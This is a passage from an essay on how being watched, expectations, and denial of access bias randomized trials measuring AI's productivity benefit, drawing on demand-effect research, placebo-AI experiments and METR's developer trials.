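Here b is the effect of effort without AI, and c is the effect of AI without effort. If being watched raises effort by the same amount in both arms, the increase in the b term cancels, as in the standard defence. But the R term changes only in the AI arm, so the bias is R times the increase in effort. If R is 20 percentage points and effort rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the trial overstates the benefit of AI by 4 points. If effort and AI are substitutes, R is negative and the trial understates the benefit.

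Blinding would not remove this problem, even if a placebo chatbot existed. According to *Accounting for behavior in treatment effects*, double-blind drug trials also miss part of a treatment's value when the treatment works better for patients who change their behaviour, for example by exercising more.

Contact with researchers has distorted the measured effect of a treatment in at least one case. In *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) found that frequent surveys about diarrhoea led people to use more water treatment products and biased estimates of how much cleaner source water helped. Households that treat their water at home have less to gain from a cleaner source, so home treatment seems to have substituted for cleaner source water. The surveys may not have changed behaviour by making people feel observed, though.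 Jed Friedman argues in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* that the surveys in the paper's experiments probably worked as reminders. In two other experiments, on small loans, Zwane and colleagues found that surveys had no effect on borrowing.

A trial of cowpea seeds in Tanzania shows how hard it can be to tell how effort affects a result. Farmers who knew which seeds they had been given harvested 9.9 kg from modern seeds and 7.2 kg from traditional ones. When farmers didn't know, the figures were 9.9 and 9.4 kg, which suggests that most of the modern seeds' advantage came from farmers' knowledge of what they were planting. But Berk Özler, in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, points out that these averages leave out the farmers who never harvested anything from the seeds, who were more than half of the total. Counting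 those farmers as zeros, and assuming that the groups started out equal in size, Özler gets 4.6 against 3.5 kg when farmers knew and 4.2 against 3.5 kg when they didn't. On these figures, knowledge slightly increased the harvest from modern seeds and didn't change the harvest from traditional ones, which is what we would expect if effort and good seeds were complements. Both readings are uncertain because the numbers were small and many farmers dropped out.

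### Which effect a decision needs

So far the target has been the effect on unwatched people, but some workplaces watch their staff too. If a firm logs what its staff do on their computers, a manager deciding whether to buy an AI system wants to know how much it will help people who are being logged. The effect on watched people may then be the right target, and the differential observer effect is no longer a bias. This is a good reply to the whole worry, provided that the trial's watching resembles the firm's. Being recorded by a researcher for a month differs from being watched by a boss who decides on promotions, and w would need more than two values to describe both kinds of watching.

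Özler argues that no government would hand out the seeds without telling farmers what they were, so a policymaker should care about the result from farmers who knew. In Özler's view, calling that result biased confuses internal validity (whether a trial gets the right answer for its own setting) with external validity (whether the answer holds elsewhere). Chassang and colleagues also treat unobserved effort as a problem of external validity. However, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne say that any interaction between the study and the treatment undermines internal validity, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also lists Hawthorne effects under internal validity.

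The right label for the problem depends on its cause. If both arms get the same attention and that attention makes AI more useful, the trial still correctly measures the AI's effect on people who are being observed. But if staff send encouraging emails only to the AI arm, the emails cause part of the difference between the arms, so the estimate is wrong even for people who are being observed.

Özler's argument also covers only part of what participants in an AI trial know. People who use a chatbot at work know they have one, so the estimate should include the effects of their trust or distrust of it. But people who work without one usually haven't just been denied it by random assignment, so the estimate should exclude the effects of any disappointment the control group feels about its assignment.

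McCarney and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if patients do better in trials, clinics could run ordinary care more like a trial. A firm could do the same with AI, for instance by having a colleague review how people use it, which would make the trial's result a better forecast of the AI's effect in ordinary use. Ung and colleagues are less optimistic about medicine, because clinics often can't reproduce a trial's practices or don't know which of them mattered.

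Before collecting data, researchers should define the effect they want to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for reporting one, with fields for the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the study period. The template has no field for how closely researchers watched participants, but the description of the population could include this ("developers whose screens were recorded").

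In trials of misuse risk, volunteers stand in for attackers who may be far more determined, so the effect of AI assistance on volunteers is not quite the effect of interest, whether or not they are watched. Some trials are designed to measure the most a model could contribute rather than what it typically contributes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological risks, draws on interviews in which most experts said that participants in such trials should have AI training or experience. Many also noted that people in the AI arm often use the AI less than researchers expect.

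If watching makes students try harder, it may therefore make them more like the attacker. In the equation above, the uplift for someone with effort e is c + R × e, so a trial with half-hearted students understates the danger if effort and AI are complements and overstates it if they are substitutes. But students and attackers may differ in more than effort. A student might hide her ignorance from the researchers who read her chat logs, while an attacker using a commercial chatbot might hide his purpose to avoid getting caught, so they might ask quite different questions.

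## Beliefs about the study's purpose and about the AI

Participants in an AI trial usually form some idea of what the researchers hope to find, and most already have opinions about AI. Both can affect the result. A programmer who thinks the researchers want the AI to look good might work faster on the tasks where she has it, even if she finds it useless. Another programmer might have no idea what the study is for, but work more confidently with the AI because he thinks it is very capable.

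Demand characteristics are cues from which participants infer what the researchers hope to find. A programmer who hurries because of these cues is responding to demand characteristics. A colleague who is confident because he believes in the AI shows an expectancy effect, which is similar to what doctors call a placebo effect. The two effects need different remedies, since hiding the researchers' hypothesis would remove her reason to hurry but would not change his confidence.

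### Guessing what the researchers want

The psychologist Martin Orne made demand characteristics a standard concern with a 1962 paper. Economists mostly study one part of the problem, which they call experimenter demand. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) model participants who respond to their beliefs about the researcher's objectives. They note that psychologists use "demand characteristics" to also cover the mere fact of being observed.

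They also cite a 2010 review by the economist Daniel Zizzo, which discusses several sources of experimenter demand, including social pressure from the experimenter and people's inferences about how they should behave. A developer who uses AI because the staff seem keen on it is responding to social pressure. One who uses it because the task is on a list headed "AI bucket" may have read the heading as an instruction, and clearer wording would fix that.

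*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a framework in which participants who guess the hypothesis change their behaviour only if they also want to comply and have a way of doing so. A beginner in a biology laboratory who wants to please the researchers can easily consult the chatbot more often, but she can't make cells survive just by wanting to. Participants may also disagree about which result the researchers want. In a misuse-risk trial, one volunteer might think the researchers hope to expose a danger, and another that they hope to show the model is safe. If the guesses split evenly, they will mostly make the results noisier.

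Participants can also pick up cues from the staff. Experimenter expectancy, associated with the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's work in the 1960s, is the influence of researchers' hopes on how they treat participants or judge results. Blind scoring prevents this bias only in the judging, because anyone in the room with the participants can see who has a chatbot open. The few experiments that de Quidt and colleagues mention had mixed results. In one, an actor tried to create demand through the way they delivered the instructions, but failed. In another, in Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner changed how much money people gave away. METR's emailed tips may have unintentionally given developers the impression that METR hoped to see the AI used well.

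### Putting bounds on demand

Researchers can't observe what participants would have done with no wish to please. The method devised by de Quidt and colleagues gets round this by creating demand on purpose, in both directions, and measuring how far people move:

1. Researchers randomly divide the people doing a task into groups. They tell one group that they expect people who see these instructions to work more than usual, and another that they expect people to work less.
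2. They assume that people comply with these messages rather than defy them, and that any hints in the ordinary version of the study are weaker than the messages.
3. If both assumptions hold, the average that people would have produced with no wish to please lies between the averages of the two groups.
4. To put bounds on a treatment effect, researchers do this in both arms and combine the extremes.

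Suppose a firm tests whether AI helps its staff process insurance claims, and gets these averages per day. The numbers are invented.

| | "We expect less" | No message | "We expect more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 11.7 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| No-AI arm | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The ordinary estimate is that AI adds 2 claims a day. The lower bound is 11.7 − 10.2 = 1.5, which would be right if staff had been trying to make the AI look good by working harder with it and less hard without it. The upper bound is 12.3 − 9.8 = 2.5. Both bounds are above zero, so demand can't explain the whole benefit, although the firm would still have to allow for sampling error. If the messages had moved each group by 1.2 claims in either direction, the bounds would have run from −0.4 to 4.4, and the firm could not have ruled out that the AI had no effect.

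In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks, mostly economic games and choices about money. The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for a task that required real effort without performance pay, and reached 0.29 for people deciding how much to return to a stranger who had trusted them with money. A blunter message told participants "You will do us a favor" if they did more (or less). The gaps then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

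They also put bounds on a treatment effect, the extra effort people make when paid for performance. With the milder messages, the width of the bounds was only about 11% of the size of the effect. Even with the blunt messages, the bounds excluded zero.

If the standard deviation of output between workers is 30% of the average, 0.13 standard deviations is about 4% of output and 0.6 is 18%, so it matters which message better resembles the hints in an AI trial. De Quidt and colleagues believe that even their milder messages reveal more than a typical study does. AI trials make their subject unusually obvious, especially when they include a chatbot course, as Active Site's did. But neither METR nor Active Site told participants which result it wanted, so the milder messages are probably the better guide unless staff openly favor the AI.

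### From short surveys to weeks of work

The most reassuring evidence on demand effects comes from political science. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers were trying to show. In the experiment on racial bias in hiring, for example, some people read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to get more interviews, and others read the reverse. They found that this information did not alter the treatment effects. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently create a demand effect.

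This seems to clash with the large responses to "You will do us a favor". One likely reason is that anybody can follow a request to give more money or work harder, but people who have seen only one version of a survey will struggle to help confirm a hypothesis about the difference between two versions. Mummolo and Peterson's designs were also short survey tasks, such as choosing a news story or reading about a welfare recipient. People often skim online surveys, so some participants may not have read the hypothesis, although the researchers included a multiple-choice question as a check.

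Participants in an AI trial know what is being compared. Those in METR's trial worked in both arms, so a developer who wanted to make AI look good could have deliberately worked faster with it than without it. De Quidt and colleagues cite earlier work by Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, who think demand effects are likely to be stronger when the same people experience both conditions. Participants in long trials also get to know the staff, and it is harder to disappoint someone you see four times a week than a researcher you know only through a web page.

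On the other hand, working faster for eight weeks takes far more effort than ticking a different box. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants in the effort task as a 20% increase in performance pay. Online tasks usually pay little, so a 20% increase is a weak reason to work harder for weeks. Someone with a deadline on her own software project also has stronger reasons to finish it than to support a researcher's hypothesis.

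Demand therefore probably has little effect on how much people get done in a long trial. It is more likely to affect choices that take little effort, such as whether to open the chatbot or how to fill in the exit questionnaire. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But one common technique is to hide the purpose of the study, and researchers can't hide from people that they have been given an AI.

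### When people only think they have AI

Several research groups have studied the effect of belief in AI alone by giving participants a sham system with no AI in it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people online to unscramble words. Some participants read that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, either by tracking their errors or by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. In fact, everyone got the same words in random order, and the researchers never recorded the webcam image.

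The analysis of the first experiment included 255 people. Those who thought the system tracked their errors solved 71% of the puzzles, as did those who expected no help. Those who thought it was watching them solved 68%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam system and 40 without it. They solved 61% both times, although they had predicted that they would solve about 24 with the system and 21 without it, and they still thought afterwards that they had done better with it.

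People who expected more from the sham AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues see this as partial support for an effect on performance, but they did not randomize how much each person believed in the AI. Practice, for example, could explain the correlation by raising both a person's forecast and their score in whichever round came second.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to produce the opposite of a placebo effect. They attached electrodes to 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. An AI would supposedly adapt the pace to their stress for half the session and be switched off for the other half. The researchers told about half the participants that the AI had improved performance in the past, and the rest that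 it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

Demand and expectancy should have had opposite effects on participants who were told the AI would make them perform worse. Wanting to confirm what the researchers had said would have lowered their performance with the AI on, while trusting AI regardless would have raised it. Participants expected to do better with the AI whichever description they had read. They were also slightly faster with it (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%), again with no detectable difference between the descriptions. Kloft and colleagues reasonably argue that demand can't explain this, but participants might also have supposed that researchers testing an AI secretly hope it works.

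The improvement is less certain than the expectations. It amounts to 0.12 standard deviations of the difference between conditions, which an ordinary paired test would not distinguish from zero with the 58 people in the performance analysis. Kloft and colleagues detected it with a statistical model of more than 22,000 individual responses. In another model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, people appeared to take in information faster when they thought the AI was on. But only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect did not depend on whether they had, which is odd if belief was the cause.

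A follow-up with 90 people online used only the negative description and measured only expectations. Even participants who had to answer questions to show they understood the warning expected to be faster and better overall with the AI. However, they did not expect more correct answers, so the warning had some effect. One unconvinced participant said that AI models improve our performance and that this one surely would too.

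In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a normal mouse, a mouse with predictive AI, and a mouse whose AI read signals from the body. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the AI more convincing. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the normal mouse to 5.6 for both AI versions. A combined measure of speed and accuracy hardly changed (5.54 bits per second for the normal mouse, 5.57 and 5.60 for the AI versions), and neither the error rate nor standard ratings of workload and usability differed reliably. In interviews, though, participants described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick.

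Across these experiments, the word "AI" usually raises expectations, and people may go on crediting the AI afterwards. There is little reason to think the word improves scores, although studies of this size could have missed small effects. A sham gives people nothing to use, so belief can affect the result only through confidence, attention or effort. In real trials with a working chatbot, belief can also affect how long people keep asking it questions and whether they check the answers, which these experiments don't test.

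### Real models with false descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, come closer to a real trial. They gave 162 online workers a working chatbot that ran on one of six GPT or Claude models. A third of them read an accurate description of their model, a third read that they had a better model than they did, and a third read that they had a worse one. Participants used the chatbot to recreate a picture, draft a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms, with a $10 bonus for the best entry in each task.

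Before they started, people given a flattering description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people given an unflattering one. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the acronym task, the description also seems to have changed how people worked. Compared with those who thought they had a worse model, those who thought they had a better one sent more and shorter messages, paused less between them, and submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording. The differences were weaker in the other two tasks. The acronym task always came last, so the stronger differences there could be due to either its open-endedness or the time people had already spent with the chatbot.

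The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, with no detectable effect of the description. The estimate is imprecise, however. Each step up in the description was associated with a rise in quality of 0.14 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. Noisy grading also made small effects hard to detect. The grader was another AI model that agreed only modestly with human raters, who agreed only modestly with each other.

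Morabito and colleagues suggest that expectations matter less when the model produces the output regardless of how people prompt it, and more when a person has to decide whether to accept its advice. If they are right, expectations are a bigger concern in a laboratory trial than in a writing trial. A beginner in a laboratory may ruin a week's samples by trusting a chatbot's bad instructions or by ignoring its good advice.

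### Using the AI because the study is about it

Both kinds of belief can lead people to use AI more than usual. A developer might use the chatbot for a task she would ordinarily do by hand, because she thinks the study is about the chatbot or expects it to work well.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the extra use helps or hurts. Suppose AI saves this developer 20 minutes on each routine task and adds 10 minutes to each unusual one, and half her tasks are routine. Outside the trial, she would use it only for the routine tasks and save an average of 10 minutes per task. If she uses it for everything during the trial, the average saving falls to 5 minutes, and the trial understates the benefit by half. An office worker who has never bothered to try AI might start using it because of the study. If it helps him, the trial overstates what he would gain from access alone.

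Tabach's experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether participants are playing along with what they think a study wants. The 21 participants wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, after a compulsory demonstration meant to encourage them to use it. Many were Tabach's friends and classmates, who had an obvious reason to be helpful. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an exact copy of something the chatbot wrote, the two groups averaged 0.98 and 0.95. The participants may have been playing along, or people may simply write this way when nothing depends on the result. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone saw the demonstration.

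Tabach also asked participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed that it was testing how writers react to a warning about AI detection. This is a sensible way to check whether participants guessed the hypothesis, but it can't detect whether people used AI to be helpful to the researchers, because the recruitment message had already said that the study was about how people use AI writing tools.

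Participants' wish to seem competent may also bias their questionnaire answers. Someone who found the chatbot unhelpful may report more satisfaction than she feels because she worries about seeming unable to use it. A senior programmer might instead play down the AI's help to protect his reputation. Morabito and colleagues found that changes in people's ratings of their model were almost unrelated to the quality of their work, but rose with how capable they felt while using it. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measured uplift, although the finding does not prove that anyone was trying to look competent. The same caution applies to developers' forecasts of their own speed-up.

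### Is expectation a confound or part of what AI does?

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised the question of what researchers should do if belief in AI changes what people achieve in a trial. Researchers can treat behaviour driven by expectations as a confound that distorts the estimate and should be minimized, or as an integral part of realistic AI use.

The argument for keeping the effect of users' expectations in the estimate is that nobody uses AI without an opinion of it. If a programmer's faith in a chatbot makes her persist for another ten minutes, and the chatbot then finds the bug, access to the chatbot did help her find it. Kloft and colleagues' results support this view, because most of their participants seem to have arrived optimistic about the AI and stayed so even when the researchers told them it was bad. They would presumably have been about as optimistic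 at work.

The argument for removing the effect of participants' beliefs about the AI is strongest when people use the result to judge a model. Two equally capable models could produce different uplift if one has a more famous name. A company that compares this year's trial with last year's could mistake a change in public opinion for a change in the technology. First impressions also change with use. Participants in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues revised their opinions within a single session, so a one-hour trial may capture enthusiasm or distrust that fades within a month. Its result could then mislead an employer paying for a year's access.

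Misuse risk complicates both arguments. An attacker's confidence in AI might matter most before the work begins, because someone who believes a chatbot can guide them may attempt a difficult project they would otherwise have dismissed. A trial can't measure this, since it recruits and pays everyone to make the attempt. An estimate that includes the effects of expectations therefore reflects the volunteers' confidence during the work, but not whether AI would have led anyone to start.

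For decisions about giving people AI, beliefs that people would hold anyway should count as part of the effect of access, but beliefs that the study created, for instance through an enthusiastic introduction, should not, unless the employer plans to give the same introduction. For claims about what a model itself contributes, both are confounds. A sham arm could in principle help to separate the effect of belief from that of the tool, but a cheaper first step is to measure what participants expect before they start, which von Felten and colleagues recommend. On present evidence, how these beliefs are treated matters little when assessors score the finished work, because expectations have had small or undetectable effects on scores. It matters far more when the outcome is people's own opinion of how much the AI helped.

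## How people react when the trial denies them AI

People in the no-AI arm know that other participants can use a tool they can't. Some may work harder to show they can do without it, and others may lose interest. They may also use AI secretly, leave the study, or keep some of their work out of it to avoid having to do that work without AI. METR saw several of these reactions in its second coding trial and decided that it could not rely on the results.

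### Trying harder or giving up

Compensatory rivalry is extra effort by people denied the AI, to show that they can match those who have it. It is also called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill with a hammer, won, and died of the exertion. The education researcher Gary Saretsky introduced that name in 1972, in an article about a federal experiment in American schools. Private companies taught some classes for fees that depended on how much the pupils learned, and their pupils did no better than those in ordinary classes. Saretsky suspected that the ordinary teachers had worked unusually hard because the companies threatened their jobs.

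Saretsky (1975) generalized the idea in *The John Henry Effect*. People in a control group may perform unusually if they think an innovation threatens their job, pay, status or usual way of working. The paper describes four evaluations in which Saretsky believed this had happened.

People who know that a trial has denied them the AI may put in less effort, a reaction called resentful demoralization. The psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell listed it as a threat to a study's validity in their 1979 textbook on experiments outside the laboratory.

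Rivalry and demoralization bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a programming task normally takes 60 minutes without AI and 48 with it, a saving of 20%. If rivalry cuts the no-AI time to 54 minutes, the saving appears to be only 11%. If demoralization raises it to 66 minutes, the saving appears to be 27%. Both reactions can happen in the same trial and may partly cancel out.

There is little good evidence on how often rivalry or demoralization occurs. One difficulty is that researchers tend to diagnose them after seeing the results, attributing a control group's surprisingly good performance to rivalry and surprisingly bad performance to demoralization. The result can't by itself confirm either explanation. The Tanzanian cowpea trial seemed to show demoralization, because farmers who knew they had traditional seeds appeared to harvest less than those who had the same seeds without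 knowing it. But the gap disappeared when Berk Özler included the farmers who had harvested nothing.

If Saretsky was right about the cause of rivalry, it is most likely among people whose jobs AI might threaten, such as translators or illustrators. It is less likely among beginners in a biology laboratory, who have no professional reputation to defend. These beginners could more easily become demoralized, especially if they joined because they wanted to try the chatbots.

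In METR's trials, every developer works in both arms, so there is no rival group to beat. A developer could still work extra hard on the "No AI" tasks to prove that she hasn't lost her skills, or deliberately work slowly on them. But the tasks are from her own project, so working slowly would delay work she wants done.

### Secret use, dropping out and withholding tasks

Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, makes the arms more alike, so if AI helps, the trial understates how much. In the example above, suppose developers secretly use AI on a quarter of the no-AI tasks and finish those in 48 minutes, the same as in the AI arm. The average no-AI time falls from 60 to 57 minutes, and the apparent saving falls from 20% to 16%. The error is larger if people cheat mainly on the tasks where AI helps most, which are also the tasks where they are most tempted to use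 it.

People who quit a trial after learning their assignment can make the arms unequal, whereas those who refuse to join leave the comparison fair but narrow the group it applies to. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without AI, and half of the 80 who would have failed quit in frustration. The success rate among the 60 who stay is 33%. If 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and nobody in that arm quits, the AI will seem to do harm. Counting everyone who quit as a failure, as Hong and colleagues did in the biology trial, solves this problem. It works less well when the outcome is time, because an unfinished task has no finishing time.

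Participants can withhold tasks only when they choose their own. A developer who dreads a certain job by hand can leave it off the list she gives the researchers and do it with AI in her own time. The comparison between working with and without AI is still fair for the tasks on the list, but those tasks are no longer typical of her work.

Only rivalry and demoralization are observer effects in the full sense, because they change how well someone works under a given condition. Secret use is non-compliance, because people don't follow their assignment. Dropping out and withholding are selection, because they change which people or tasks end up in the data. A developer who withholds a task and does it with AI is working just as she would have without the trial. Her behaviour biases the estimate mainly because the trial has a rule against AI, rather than because she is being watched. The boundary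 isn't perfectly sharp, since the same resentment could make one person slow down and another quit.

| Reaction | What changes | Type | Likely error if AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory rivalry | Effort without AI | Observer effect | Benefit understated |
| Resentful demoralization | Effort without AI | Observer effect | Benefit overstated |
| Secret use of AI | Tools used in the no-AI arm | Non-compliance | Benefit understated |
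| Refusing to join | People in the trial | Selection | Benefit understated if AI enthusiasts refuse and gain most |
| Quitting after assignment | People left in each arm | Selection | Either direction |
| Withholding tasks | Tasks in the trial | Selection | Benefit understated if AI would help most with those tasks |

### METR's second coding trial

METR started the trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result of its first trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the new trial's design.

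The trial had 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and younger ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR followed much the same procedure as in the first trial but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

During 2025, more open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole programming task with little help. According to METR (2026), this made it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the trial, because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was "torn" about returning because they wanted to help but also enjoyed using AI.

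Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it. One completed none of their no-AI tasks, so there was no way to compare that person's work with and without AI.

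METR estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither interval rules out no effect or a small slowdown. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with them and considers the trial's data very weak evidence of how much more.

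Some people reported that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rightly objects to this, but exaggerates when he writes that developers will no longer work without AI. Many developers in the trial did work without it, and METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the selection to developers' rising expectations of AI, but believes the pay cut contributed. It is hard to say how much each mattered. The tools, the pay and the mix of projects all changed between the two trials, so comparing the trials can't separate the causes.

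### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, because the trial lost the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which the remaining developers expected it to help most.

Even a few missing tasks can greatly change the saving a trial measures. A developer might have ten tasks, nine of which take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, a saving of 4%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to about 45, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

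This argument depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, because developers in it thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down. However, people can be wrong about the average benefit and still be right about which tasks benefit more than others.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent blogger TFD (2026) tested this with the trial's published data, using forecasts that developers had made before they knew whether they could use AI for a task. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, by 5% on the other tasks, and by 6% overall. This suggests that developers' forecasts contain some information, which supports METR's view.

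The evidence is thin, though. TFD did not estimate the uncertainty in these figures, and chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, to get an estimate that leaned towards large speed-ups. A cut-off in minutes also tends to pick out long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task. Perhaps AI saves a larger share of the time on long tasks, whatever developers predict.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% speed-up. As a rough allowance for selection, TFD supposed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. That gave an overall speed-up of 20%. TFD stresses that this can't really correct for missing data. The true speed-up could also be higher than 20%, since a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI saves 90% of the time,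 far more than the effects from which TFD extrapolated.

Two other problems probably made the trial understate the benefit. If developers gave up on the no-AI tasks that turned out to be hardest, the ones they finished would make working by hand look quicker than it is. The design also had developers do one task at a time, although some now run several agents at once. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff. The person with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the savings.

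Other reactions could have made AI look better than it is. Developers who resented a no-AI assignment may have worked on it slowly, and the hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry. Even willing developers may have been out of practice at working without AI. They would have been just as rusty if nobody had been studying them, so this isn't an observer effect, but it means the trial compared work done with AI to work by people who had recently lost it. Someone who had never depended on AI, or who had a few months to readjust, might do the same work faster without it.

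Some developers said they now attempted different types of tasks that suited AI. Suppose one of them submits a diagram of how the parts of a project fit together, which would take ten hours by hand and one with AI. The trial would count nine hours saved, although she would never have spent ten hours on it. In the analysis of Claude Code sessions, METR looked closely at a small sample of one staff member's work. Nearly half of it, measured by how long it would have taken by hand, was work this person would not have done without AI. Developers may also have withheld tasks like these from the trial, so it is unclear how many it included.

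It is also hard to tell which way some of the measurement problems bias the results. Developers using agents often did unrelated work while they waited, and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. The trial understated the time saved if they counted the waiting, and overstated it if they left out time spent checking on the agent. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests they wrote. Extra tests would be a benefit that measuring time doesn't capture, but extra code is not always useful. In METR's first trial, according to Kwa (2026), developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI.

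METR is probably right about the direction of the bias in task times. Developers reported withholding tasks and avoiding the trial, whereas nobody has shown that those who took part slowed down out of resentment. But "lower bound" is too strong if it suggests that the true speed-up can't be below 4% or 18%. Selection may lower such estimates on average, but chance could have raised these two, and both intervals include a slowdown. The case is also weaker for productivity than for time, because saving hours on low-value work does not make a developer much more productive.

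### Why the problem grows as people depend on AI

This kind of trial will miss more of AI's benefit as AI improves. Suppose developers withhold from the trial every task on which AI would save more than half their time. If savings are spread evenly between 0% and 60%, the true average is 30%, but the trial measures 25%. If better tools later raise the range to between 20% and 90%, the true average is 55%, but the trial measures only 35%. The trial can never measure an average saving above 50%, however good the AI gets.

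What people expect from AI can cause the same problem even if the AI doesn't improve, because it affects whether they join and what they submit. Those expectations are rising. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI multiplied the value of their work. Looking back, they gave a median answer of 1.3 for March 2025. The median was 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. METR suspects the answers may be too high, but someone who wrongly believes AI doubles the value of their work is just as likely to refuse to give it up as someone who is right.

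People's reluctance to work without AI makes trials more expensive, because researchers have to pay them enough to accept it. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated pay.

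People's refusals to work without AI show how much they like working with it, but are a poor measure of how much faster it makes them. Kwa, a researcher at METR, treats the refusals as evidence that AI works in a note on its effect on researchers' output, and argues that the speed-up was large enough for developers' preferences to rule out a randomized trial. But people may want to keep using AI for other reasons. Kwa also mentions that programming with AI can be fun, and that researchers may spend more time on it than its value justifies.

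Dependence on AI also makes it less clear what the no-AI arm represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition of human uplift studies as comparing AI with "status quo tools", such as internet search. For many programmers, AI is now part of the status quo, and few of them would ever work an afternoon without it outside a trial.

Bowley doubts that an effective controlled trial is still practical. METR's February report listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks set by the researchers, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. The last option would leave developers little reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR acknowledges that it would be worse at detecting small effects and would make people more reluctant to join, since they would risk having to work without AI throughout.

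METR has since piloted a version of the fixed-task design in which nobody has to give up AI. As described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, which gives an AI model further training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

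Participants in this design can't withhold tasks, and they have much less reason to refuse to join. Those with the older model could still feel unfairly treated if they know which one they have, but probably less so than people with no AI. The drawback is that the trial only measures how much better one model is than another. Researchers could run a new comparison for each generation of models and multiply the speed-ups together, but they would still need at least one trial in which some people work without AI to learn how much faster people are with it.

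## Coding trials

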